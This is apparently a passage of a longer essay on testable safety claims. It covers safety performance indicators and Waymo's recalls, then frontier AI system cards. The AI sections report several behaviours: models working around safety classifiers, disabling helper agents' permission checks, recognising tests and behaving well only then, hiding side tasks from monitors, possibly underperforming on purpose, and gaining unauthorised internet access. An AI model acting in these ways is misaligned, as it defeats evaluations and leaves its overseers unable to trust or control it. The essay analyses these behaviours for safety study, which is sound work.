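Companies also track ordinary performance metrics, often called key performance indicators, such as how smoothly a vehicle corners. Smooth cornering matters to passengers but may have nothing to do with crashes, so it isn't an SPI unless a safety claim depends on it. Even a safety-related metric can lack a threshold. If a camera misses 1 per cent of objects, nobody can judge whether that is good enough without knowing what the other sensors catch.

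The value must also come from measurement. A count of actual battery ventings would qualify, unlike the rate that Boeing calculated. Companies can measure their own work too, for instance by counting maintenance mistakes per thousand repairs.

The definition doesn't specify when a company must choose the threshold. If the company chooses it after seeing the data, an SPI protects the claim from refutation as well as the word "minimal" would. UL explains that UL 4600 defines no pass/fail criteria for safety and sets no acceptable level of risk, so a developer can comply with the standard while choosing a very lenient threshold.

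### What a violation shows

A violation refutes the claim attached to the SPI, but the absence of violations doesn't establish that the claim is true. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, give two reasons. An SPI usually detects only some of the ways its claim could be false, and a large safety case has too many claims for each to have an SPI.

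Suppose the shuttle company counts a failure only when the vehicle's own sensors detected a pedestrian. If a shuttle failed to detect a woman in a wheelchair and drove past her, the count would not increase, so the SPI would show no problem even though the claim was false.

A violation can also refute a small claim without refuting the top-level claim, as with the gap in the factory press's cage. Ratiu and colleagues treat such a violation as a hidden defect in the safety case that could lead to an unacceptable risk, so the company has to investigate even if the vehicle still seems safe.

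### A fleet that may have one event per 100 million km

For rare events, one bad outcome may not violate a safety performance indicator. Koopman gives the example of a budget of one incident of some type per 100 million km. A single incident might be the one the budget allows, so the company has to look at the whole fleet's record.

Suppose the fleet has driven 50 million km and the company will sound an alarm at three events. If the claim is true, the expected number of events is 0.5, and the chance of a false alarm is

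1 − e^(−0.5)(1 + 0.5 + 0.5²/2) ≈ 0.014,

or about 1.4 per cent. But suppose the true rate is three times the claimed one. The expected number is then 1.5, and the chance of seeing fewer than three events is

e^(−1.5)(1 + 1.5 + 1.5²/2) ≈ 0.81.

The alarm therefore misses a tripled rate about 81 per cent of the time. Three or more events are about 13 times as likely at the tripled rate as at the claimed rate, so an alarm is strong evidence against the claim. The absence of an alarm is very weak evidence for the claim, because fewer than three events are only 1.2 times as likely at the claimed rate as at the tripled rate.

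The company can lower the threshold, which catches more bad fleets but causes more false alarms, or wait until the fleet has driven further.

| Distance driven | Alarm at | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of missing a tripled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million km | 1 event | 39% | 22% |
| 50 million km | 2 events | 9% | 56% |
| 50 million km | 3 events | 1.4% | 81% |
| 200 million km | 6 events | 1.7% | 45% |
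| 500 million km | 11 events | 1.4% | 12% |
| 1,000 million km | 18 events | 1.4% | 0.7% |

How the company groups its data also affects the chance of a false alarm and how soon an alarm can come. If it checks ten separate blocks of 50 million km and raises an alarm when any block has three events, it misses a tripled rate about 12 per cent of the time, the same as with one count over 500 million km. The chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 13 per cent, nearly ten times that of the single count, but the separate blocks can raise an alarm years earlier.

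These distances are long even for a big fleet. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was driving about two million miles a week in October 2025, according to *Investigation*, a notice from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. At that pace, Waymo would need almost four months to drive 50 million km and six years to drive a billion. But one of its software releases that year was in wide use for about two months, or less than 30 million km, so a count of very rare events provides little evidence about any single release.

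### Leading and lagging indicators

Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as collisions, while leading indicators count precursors of harm, such as unexpected fail-safe activations. UL 4600 doesn't accept lagging indicators alone.

Precursors happen often enough to test a safety claim early. Suppose the company claims that its vehicles brake hard no more than once per 100,000 km. If the claim is true, it should expect at most about 500 cases in 50 million km, and an alarm set at 550 would go off less than 2 per cent of the time. If the true rate were only 20 per cent higher than claimed, the alarm would fail to go off about 2 per cent of the time. With collisions, the same distance wasn't enough to detect a tripled rate reliably.

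However, hard braking may be a poor guide to collisions. A vehicle that fails to detect pedestrians doesn't brake for them, so its hard-braking count could fall while it became more dangerous. UL 4600 therefore highly recommends comparing predictions from leading indicators with the harm that lagging indicators later record, and recalibrating the leading ones.

Engineers can look for indicators in the safety case itself. Rees, Casey and colleagues (2023) did this in *A discussion on the use of Eliminative Argumentation (EA) to identify Key Performance Indicators* for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator, from its own beams. They searched an argument of about 500 claims, doubts and other elements for anything the machine could measure, and found 12 lagging and seven leading indicators. CERN's experts thought these reasonable and said their existing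 monitoring already covered most of them.

Rees and colleagues call all 19 of their indicators key performance indicators, but some have the form of an SPI. One allows the system to lose track of the particle bunches and dump the beam at the wrong moment no more than once in 365 days. Another sets no limit and only counts how often the electronics dump the beam because energy levels are out of range.

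### Indicators for the indicators

"Our SPIs will warn us before the safety case fails" is itself a safety claim, and it could be false. Ratiu and colleagues, who include engineers from the Volkswagen group, wrote out the argument for it. Their top-level claim, that SPIs keep a safety case valid for the whole life of a product, rests on three others: the company has defined enough of the right SPIs, it collects and analyses violations in time, and it responds to them adequately. An adequate response might be to repair the software, correct the safety case, slow the vehicles down or take the fleet off the road.

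They then listed 11 challenges to this argument and proposed eight "meta-SPIs", monitors that look for signs that a challenge is correct.

| Challenge | What the meta-SPI detects |
|---|---|
| The system and its surroundings are too complex for any set of SPIs. | A loss without any violation lower in the safety case |
| SPIs miss too many false claims, predict too poorly, or leave too much of the safety case uncovered (three challenges). | A violation high in the safety case without any lower down |
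| Analysis takes too long to prevent a loss. | A repeat violation before analysts have finished with earlier ones |
| Analysts can't find the cause in time. | A violation for which they find no conclusive cause |
| Patterns among violations don't reveal what has changed, or other data don't help to improve the SPIs (two challenges). | Continuing violations that the data don't explain |
| The response is too late or doesn't work. | Further violations of the same SPI after the response |
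| Revised SPIs predict no better than the old ones. | High-level violations that still come as a surprise |
| Restricting the vehicles' operation isn't enough. | Further violations under the restrictions |

The first monitor makes a company's confidence in its SPIs refutable. If a shuttle kills someone while every lower-level indicator looks normal, the company has to count the death against its budget and also accept that its indicators gave no warning. But this monitor reveals the gap only after the loss.

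Several of the others have no threshold. A response counts as ineffective if it "does not sufficiently prevent further violations", and a defender could argue that two more violations after a repair are few enough. By Koopman and Kane's definition, a monitor like this isn't an SPI until someone adds a threshold. Ratiu and colleagues describe their list as a starting point and haven't yet tried it on a real fleet.

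### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo vehicle slowed to 5 mph for one and then drove on while the arm was still out. Waymo found this through its own monitoring. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the regulator, NHTSA, describes the case. In October, Waymo's engineers investigated why such events were becoming more common. They attributed the increase to a new release that had changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The software sometimes treated a Waymo vehicle waiting for a bus as blocking the bus, and moved the vehicle on to clear the road.

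Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions. The company noticed a rising count and acted before anyone was hurt, which is how an SPI is supposed to work. But the report gives neither the number of school buses the vehicles encountered nor the rate of violations Waymo would have accepted.

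Waymo also said it believed its software updates had "meaningfully improved performance" (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*). Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) adds that Waymo considered the fixes sufficient to boost safety and refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts. The first statement reports a belief and describes the size of the improvement only with the word "meaningfully", so later violations would hardly contradict it.

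On 12 January 2026, another Waymo passed a school bus in Austin. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes a different cause. The vehicle stopped and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the vehicle drove past the extended stop arms. Waymo could still truthfully say that it had repaired the fault in the recall, which was software that prioritized clearing the road over staying stopped. But the event counts against the broader claim that its vehicles now stay stopped for school buses. An SPI that tracked only the software fault would have missed this event.

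In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the remedy had been adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. This contradicts any claim that the fix ended the problem, but the fix may still have made incidents less frequent. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while NHTSA's earlier evaluation stayed open for almost a year after the repair, so most of the incidents could have come later even if their rate fell by two thirds. Checking whether the rate fell would require dividing the counts from before and after the fix by the number of school buses the vehicles met in each period.

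Outsiders can't do that division because the regulator's filing marks the total count as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The article also points out that opening a query is not a finding that the fix failed. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March. The claim about citations is definite, but a violation leads to a citation only if someone reports it, and the first event Waymo found never led to one. Summer school closures also make citations less likely, whether or not the fix worked.

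### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

The record on freeways is easier to interpret because Waymo stopped, made repairs and started again. In April 2026, six of its vehicles drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix, and Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put mitigations in place. On 18 May, seven vehicles drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo then restricted freeway driving again until it could find and address the root causes, according to its account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). It began installing new software on 16 June and returning to freeways on 25 June.

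By going back, Waymo implied that it had dealt with the causes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), drawing on the next recall, reports that Waymo's vehicles were then involved in eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. There were no collisions or injuries, but Ratiu and colleagues' monitor for ineffective responses is meant to detect cases like this, where vehicles enter closed lanes after two rounds of repairs.

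California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) drew a similar conclusion. It barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite corrective actions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" (quoted in Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Testing that description requires knowing how many closures the vehicles passed correctly and how few failures count as isolated.

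They would also have to agree on what to count. The 13 events of April and May happened on only three dates, so Waymo might prefer to count the closures entered rather than the vehicles, much as the pump manufacturer could count faulty pumps rather than bad hours.

Waymo also says that its vehicles have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The freeway incidents don't contradict this, because nobody crashed. A lagging indicator for serious crashes could therefore have stayed well within its limit all year while a specific claim about construction zones failed repeatedly.

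### How companies can immunize an indicator

Suppose the fleet with the budget of one event per 100 million km records its third event after 50 million km. The company should now give up its claim, but it has several ways to avoid doing so.

The developer can raise the threshold to four events. Most readers would not notice, because the claimed rate stays the same, but the chance of missing a tripled rate rises from 81 to 93 per cent. The developer can also restart the count with every software release, arguing that new software is a new product. If each release drives 28 million km, a fleet with triple the claimed rate would set off the alarm in only about one release in 20.

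The company might also reclassify one of the three events as a remote assistant's mistake and drop it, which brings the count back to two. This is fair if the claim was only about the software. But assistants also prevent accidents, so the company would then have to add every event the software would have caused if an assistant hadn't stepped in. Passengers and pedestrians need a claim about the whole service, including the assistants in Michigan.

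Finally, the company can narrow the operating domain, the set of roads and conditions in which its vehicles may drive. In November, Waymo took its vehicles off freeways as an interim remedy. That was a sensible precaution, and Ratiu and colleagues list such restrictions among the proper responses to a violation. The restriction becomes an immunizing move if the company then declares that the freeway events are outside the claim and that the claim was never wrong.

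If a condition is excluded from the claim, the distance driven under it must be excluded along with the events. Suppose all three events happened on freeways, where the fleet drove 20 of its 50 million km. Excluding freeways leaves no events in 30 million km. By the rule of three, that record rules out only rates above ten events per 100 million km, so it gives little support to a claim of one per 100 million km.

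Sometimes a company has good reason to change an SPI, for example because engineers find that a sensor has been counting shadows as near misses. It can change the rule for future data while recording that the old claim failed under the old rule. UL 4600 has some provisions for such changes. It requires developers to link SPI data to the version of the item that produced it, and to consider whether each software update requires new SPIs. A company could also run the old and new counts side by side for a while, so that a reviewer can see whether the change made the violation disappear.

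Publication makes it harder for a company to change a safety claim or its threshold unnoticed. If the company publishes both, along with its event count and distance driven, anyone can repeat the fleet calculation. US recall law already forces some disclosure. When Waymo responded to a problem with flooded roads in 2026 by tightening its weather limits, NHTSA told it to file an amended report describing the final remedy, so Waymo couldn't make the tighter limits the whole remedy without disclosing it. But the risk of lawsuits discourages companies from publishing thresholds voluntarily, and competitors that publish none look no worse. A regulator could remove this competitive disadvantage by requiring the same figures from every operator.

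Outside reviewers help most when they have their own data. Cameras on school buses in Austin recorded passing vehicles, and the school district documented 19 violations by Waymo vehicles. Waymo can't leave these violations out of the district's records, though it can dispute their causes.

Regulators should also fix their thresholds in advance. Potter reports that before the DMV reopens the freeways to Waymo, it wants proof that the company's system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Unless the DMV defines "reliably", it could accept or reject almost any record. Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel, so it and the DMV could agree now on how many closures the system must handle. If the vehicles handled 300 varied closures correctly without help from the specialists, that would rule out a failure rate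 above 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The DMV would then have to decide whether 1 per cent is low enough to protect road workers.

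## Safety claims about frontier AI models

A robotaxi on a freeway has one task, so Waymo and its regulator can agree on how many lane closures it must handle and then count the failures. A frontier AI model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, writes software, answers medical questions and operates other programs for millions of people. Its developer has to make claims about harms that have never happened, such as terrorists using the model to create a new disease, and about what the model would do when nobody is checking.

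Developers publish safety claims about frontier models in three kinds of document. A safety framework lists the abilities that would call for stronger protections, as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) does. A system card reports the tests on a new model. A risk report covers all of a company's models, and Anthropic has committed to publishing one every three to six months.

### What the companies claim

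A safety claim may be about what a model can do, how much risk is left after safeguards, or the model's alignment, which is how well its goals and behaviour match what its developers intend. The examples in the table come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and the page on which OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra.

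| Source | Claim | What would contradict it | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September | Mythos 5.1 "does not cross the CB-2 threshold" for help with new biological or chemical weapons. | A well-funded team can use it in place of a world-leading specialist. | Which test result would show this |
| Anthropic, September | "[W]e do not observe a sustained, AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in AI progress. | Progress runs at twice its old pace because AI does the research. | How long "sustained" is |
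| OpenAI, July | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risks". | More harm gets past the safeguards than OpenAI considers acceptable. | How much that is |
| Anthropic, September | The risk of catastrophe from misalignment is "low rather than very low". | The probability is higher than "low" allows. | What probability "low" stands for |
| Anthropic, February | "No dangerous coherent misaligned goals" | A model persistently pursues a harmful aim of its own. | How dangerous or coherent the aim must be |
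| OpenAI, September | Astra is "our most aligned model". | An earlier OpenAI model behaves better. | Which tests decide |

Anthropic's policy defines CB-2 in some detail. It describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, a pool of perhaps hundreds of specialists whom the model might replace, and harm at least comparable to COVID-19. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) quotes a looser Google DeepMind threshold, which covers a model "[c]apable of significantly enabling a non-expert to develop known biothreats", and someone has to decide what "significantly" means.

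However, Anthropic writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. A critic therefore knows which ability would refute the claim about CB-2, but not which test result would make Anthropic withdraw it. Anthropic explains that AI is developing too fast to give this detail, and a test that was hard last year may be useless now. But a company could specify the deciding result for each new model shortly before testing it.

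The words "low" and "very low" are harder to test. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its system card for an earlier model, Mythos 5. The summary had called alignment risk "low", while the body of the card called it "very low". Anyone could find this inconsistency by comparing the two passages, but no test result could show which word was right unless someone had assigned a probability to each.

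Comparisons with older models are easier to check. OpenAI claims in its safety overview that GPT-6 Astra is "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than GPT-5.6 Sol, based partly on difficult requests from real users. Anyone with the same requests could repeat the comparison, but confirming the result would not show that Astra is safe enough.

Developers don't write a model's goals into it, so claims about its goals rest on interpreting its behaviour. When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, the model sometimes worked around safety classifiers or started helper agents with their permission checks switched off. This happened in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the monitored outputs, and Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task "rather than pursuing any independent goal". Someone with the logs could check the percentage, but they could check the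 judgement about goals only if Anthropic said what an independent goal would look like in those logs. One sign might be workarounds that continue after the task is done.

### The higher biology threshold

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) announced two versions of one model, Fable for everyone and Mythos, with looser safeguards, for approved organisations. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed the CB-2 threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but complained about how the company had reached it.

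Nobody can test the claim directly, because that would mean helping a team build a weapon. Anthropic uses substitute tests instead. In one, teams had 16 hours to solve a research problem with the model's help, and graders scored their reports. One problem involved bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria.

In that exercise, 13 of the 16 people working on bacteriophages said they couldn't have finished in time without Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no report had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic described "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" by the model.

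Some results suggested that the model was more dangerous, and others that it was limited. Mowshowitz wrote, "We need clarity on what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold." If Anthropic had announced beforehand that a feasibility score of 6 would count as crossing the threshold, the low scores would have come from a test that the model could have failed.

It is also unclear how much a low score shows. The best report overall came from a team of phage experts, and even it scored no higher than 3 for feasibility. Perhaps nobody can write a feasible plan in 16 hours, however good the advice. Anthropic could test this by adding a world-leading specialist to a few teams without telling the graders. If those teams also scored no higher than 3, the exercise couldn't detect the kind of expertise that CB-2 is about.

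Anthropic had run a similar exercise with Mythos 5.1, on protecting crops from an engineered disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease and three had only general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' reports apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The organisers concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, and Anthropic agreed.

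That sounds close to what CB-2 describes, although these specialists weren't necessarily among the best few hundred in the world. Anthropic still judged that the model fell short, citing weak new ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. Anthropic may well be right, but results from five teams could hardly have settled the matter. Even if the model had completely erased the specialists' advantage, their two teams would have had a one in ten chance of taking the top two places.

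The scale Anthropic's expert reviewers already use could naturally serve as a refutation condition. They rate a model's help from 0 to 4, where 4 means its insights are comparable to those of a "world-leading expert". No reviewer has yet given a model a 4, but Anthropic hasn't committed to a number of 4s that would refute its safety claim. The reviewers also disagree. Two chemists found Mythos 5.1 comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0.

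Mowshowitz's larger worry is a sudden jump in capability. Each model is moderately better than the last, so no comparison looks dramatic until the day someone finds a way around the remaining weaknesses. He wrote, "I am not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance." NASA's staff had a similar problem when they compared each foam strike with earlier ones instead of with the original requirement.

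His doubt can be tested too. Researchers could pick a harmless skill at which models improved abruptly, run the same kind of exercise on models from before and after the jump, and check whether the scores showed any sign of the jump in advance. If they did, he would have less reason to doubt the method.

Anthropic has partly protected itself against a wrong judgement. It restricted access to advanced biology in Mythos 5.1 even though it had judged the model to be below the CB-2 threshold. It also applied the protections required at the lower threshold, CB-1, which covers help with known weapons, whether or not the model had crossed it. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic had set as the mark for a notable result. In the summary of its system card, Anthropic judged that the model has CB-1 capabilities. In its discussion of these results,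 it wrote only that the model "may" cross the threshold, a claim that no result could contradict.

Mowshowitz rejects the judgement that AI hasn't doubled the pace of AI progress. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The threshold of 2 lies inside that range, so the estimate can't show whether AI has crossed it. The two sides also have to agree on what they are measuring, because Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress. But they can at least argue about an estimate, because the policy sets a numerical threshold.

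### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests. One of its responses to the researchers included the sentence "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening."

Suppose, with invented figures, that a good model passes 99 per cent of tests and a bad one passes half. If the tests were independent, a bad model would pass 20 in a row less than once in a million times, so 20 passes would be excellent evidence that the model is good. But a model that behaves badly in real use might behave well whenever it recognises a test.

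Now suppose the bad model recognises nine tests out of ten, and passes those as often as a good model would. It would pass all 20 tests about 30 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for a good model. Someone who was 90 per cent sure the model was good should be only about 96 per cent sure after 20 passes. If the bad model recognised every test, no number of passes would be evidence that the model is good.

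Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It said readers should consider this absence together with the findings on evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring. OpenAI also revised a passage on what it calls verbalized metagaming, in which a model reasons in writing about how it will be graded.

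Counting the times a model writes that it is being tested gives only a minimum for how often it recognises a test, since it may do so without mentioning it. Mythos 5.1 was among the best models Anthropic had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks unnoticed. Anthropic called this "weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor".

Evaluation awareness doesn't show that a model is misaligned, since a model that notices it is being tested may behave just as it always does. But it does make testing a poor way to find out how the model behaves when it doesn't think it is being tested.

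### "It is only hiding it"

Developers can ignore evaluation awareness, but critics can exploit it just as easily. Such a critic calls a model misaligned if it misbehaves in a test, and says it is hiding its misalignment if it behaves well. But if good behaviour never lowers his suspicion, it is inconsistent for him to let bad behaviour raise it, for the same reason that a pass can't support a claim that no failure would weaken. Unless his claim has a time limit, no amount of good behaviour would refute it, which is the asymmetry Herley found in warnings about security.

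A developer and a critic could make their claims testable by predicting how much more often a model will exceed its authority in real use than in tests. The developer might predict at most twice as often, and the critic at least five times as often. They would need the same definition of exceeding authority, similar tasks and the same monitoring in both settings, and enough cases to measure the ratio of the two rates. A ratio of 1.2 would then count against the critic's claim, and a ratio of 8 against the developer's.

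Researchers can vary whether a model recognises that it is being tested. They could build tests from records of real work and check whether the model can tell them from genuine requests better than chance. Or they could look for the internal activity that accompanies recognition, suppress it and run the test again. If the model's behaviour stayed the same, a critic who suspected that it behaved well only because it recognised the test should become less suspicious. If its behaviour got much worse, the developer could no longer rely on the original result.

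One version of the critic's claim remains, which is that the model may behave well wherever anyone can check until it has a chance to cause a catastrophe. No good behaviour could refute this, but it requires the model to be very good at hiding its intentions, and researchers can measure related skills. Anthropic's August risk assessment relied on the claim that its models probably lacked strong abilities of this kind. The results for Mythos 5.1 weakened that claim somewhat, which shows that evidence can bear on it. A model might also fail such a test on purpose, so a low score is weaker evidence about its abilities than a high one.

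### The incidents of 2026

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during tests of their hacking skills. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models reached the internet because another company's test environment was misconfigured. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the Institute's own tests. OpenAI also disclosed an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

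The configuration mistake explains how the models got online in the July cases, but not what they did there. In the British test, the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. In all these Claude incidents, the testers had also deliberately switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Taking comfort from that assumes the safeguards would have stopped the models. By the checklist for assumptions added after an accident, this assumption is safe to rely on only after someone has tested it, for example by repeating the tests in a sealed environment with the safeguards on.

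Before the incidents, Anthropic had rated alignment risk "very low". In August it raised the rating to "low". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic made the change because the disclosures had left it less certain, though it said its arguments "likely still support" the old rating.

Anthropic let unfavourable evidence count against its claim, so the change wasn't an immunizing move. But the change added nothing testable, because "low" is compatible with any number of further incidents. Anthropic had found the first three by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. It could have predicted no incidents in the next 141,000 comparable tests. That prediction would have had only about a 5 per cent chance of coming true if the incident rate had stayed the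 same.

Anthropic's count of three incidents was easier to refute, and Anthropic did so itself. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, it found a set that its search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic had relied on an AI agent for the search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

OpenAI's response included a more testable claim, based on a new evaluation of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task exceeds its permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it has in normal use, attacked something outside its authorised target 48 per cent of the time. OpenAI reports a rate of 0 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. How much that result shows depends on the number of trials, since no attacks in 100 trials would rule out only rates above about 3 per cent. It also depends on whether Astra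 detected that it was being tested and how closely its training resembled the test. OpenAI later expanded its system card to explain which evaluations it had built after training.

Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic asking whether it would commit to guardrails that "guarantee no recurrence", and complained that its earlier reply hadn't answered this. A single new incident would refute such a guarantee, but no company could honestly give it on the evidence available. It would be fairer to ask Anthropic to commit to a maximum rate of incidents and a deadline for publishing the count. Casar also pointed out that, by OpenAI's own account, an internal team had noticed its models' unauthorised communication in late May, but nobody escalated it.

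Outsiders can criticise these claims only because the companies published so much. A company that hadn't searched any transcripts would have had no incidents to explain. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz found some of the August report alarming but was grateful for it, because Anthropic didn't have to disclose everything in it.

### The dispute over AI safety cases

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both mention safety cases in their frameworks, and researchers have sketched safety cases for frontier models. Safety engineers disagree with AI researchers about what a safety case should contain.

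The philosopher Marten Kaas and Ibrahim Habli, a safety researcher at the University of York, argue that a safety claim is a claim to fallible knowledge, meaning that a developer can know a system is safe without having ruled out every possible error. A developer who says "we know the risk is low" has more to defend than one who only says it believes so, because the claim to know is false if the risk turns out to be high or if the developer never had good reasons for it.

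Habli and his colleagues at York also want safety cases to cover more than the model. Their BIG argument (for "balanced, integrated and grounded") has four connected parts:

- **Ethics:** how the developers traded safety off against values such as privacy and fairness, and whether the people affected accept the result.
- **The wider system:** which hazards arise where people use the AI, and how human oversight and other controls reduce them.
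- **Models built for one purpose:** whether the training data, test data and safety requirements suit a task such as detecting pedestrians.
- **General-purpose models:** which dangerous capabilities a model has, and how well its guardrails work.

Most safety cases for frontier models cover only the last part. Habli and colleagues consider that work essential but object that it examines capabilities apart from any particular use, often without defining "capability".

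A safety claim is easier to refute when it is about a specific use. For example, an AI system that recommends treatment for sepsis in intensive care might wrongly suggest a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for a patient whose blood pressure is already high. A hospital could set a limit on how often this happens and check its records. There is no comparable count for the claim "the model is safe", because nobody has specified what the model is for.

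Developers can reply that they don't know every use of a general-purpose model, and that the worst misuse may be one nobody planned for. That is a good reason to keep making claims about capabilities, but the hospital, or whoever else builds the model into a product, still needs to make claims about its own use.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, point out that AI researchers cite the record of safety cases in industries such as nuclear power and aviation to justify using them. That record no longer supports the researchers if they leave out the methods those industries use. They argue that the main omission is attention to a system's whole life. Engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions they made throughout its development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". Many AI safety cases, however, rely mainly on the developer's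 failure to find a problem before release.

They also criticise how AI researchers construct these arguments. One published sketch rests the claim "This AI System poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" directly on evidence, without explaining why the evidence is enough. The claim is falsifiable, since a single new kind of attack by the system would contradict it, but it is far stronger than a set of failed hacking attempts could support.

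A weakness of the comparison with aircraft is that an engineer can calculate how a thicker wing will behave, but nobody can yet predict a model's behaviour from its training in the same way. A record of careful decisions during training is a process claim, and it needs its own bridging premise to support any conclusion about what the model will do.

Evaluation awareness strengthens the case for using training records as evidence alongside test results. A model may behave well because it has recognised a test, but it can't change the record of what its developers rewarded during training. Anthropic used some of this evidence in its February risk report, which argued from its training incentives and its experience with earlier models as well as from alignment tests.

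Feakins and colleagues are less convincing about "risk cases", which argue that a system is dangerous. Some AI researchers want reviewers to read one alongside each safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the British military considered risk cases and rejected them, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. Neither point shows that risk cases and safety cases would work badly together. A separate team trying to prove a model dangerous might find a test that the model's developers would rather not run.

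### False statements under California law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), enacted in 2025, forbids developers of frontier models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from large developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

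Under this law, as with puffery in securities law, definite statements carry more legal risk than vague ones. "Our safeguards blocked every attack in 1,000 trials" could violate it if the company had left out 50 successful attacks. "We assess the risk as low" is much harder to prove false. Like the opinions in the Omnicare case, it could still mislead if the company had no basis for it. But a company that has tested its model and sincerely calls the risk low is unlikely to violate the law, whatever probability it has in mind.

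Laws and company policies can also define "catastrophic risk" differently. California's SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident of certain kinds could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Anthropic states that its scaling policy uses the term in a plain sense, for the most severe harms, and that it deals with legal definitions in a separate compliance framework. An incident that killed 60 people could therefore be catastrophic under SB 53 without contradicting a claim about catastrophic risk in Anthropic's sense.

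The law discourages vagueness in one way, by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework that describes the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities, and by penalizing them if they don't follow it. But each company writes its own thresholds, and a threshold carries the least legal risk when it is so loose that no one could ever show the company had ignored it. Legislators could fix this by requiring companies to state, before testing a model, which results would count as crossing each threshold.
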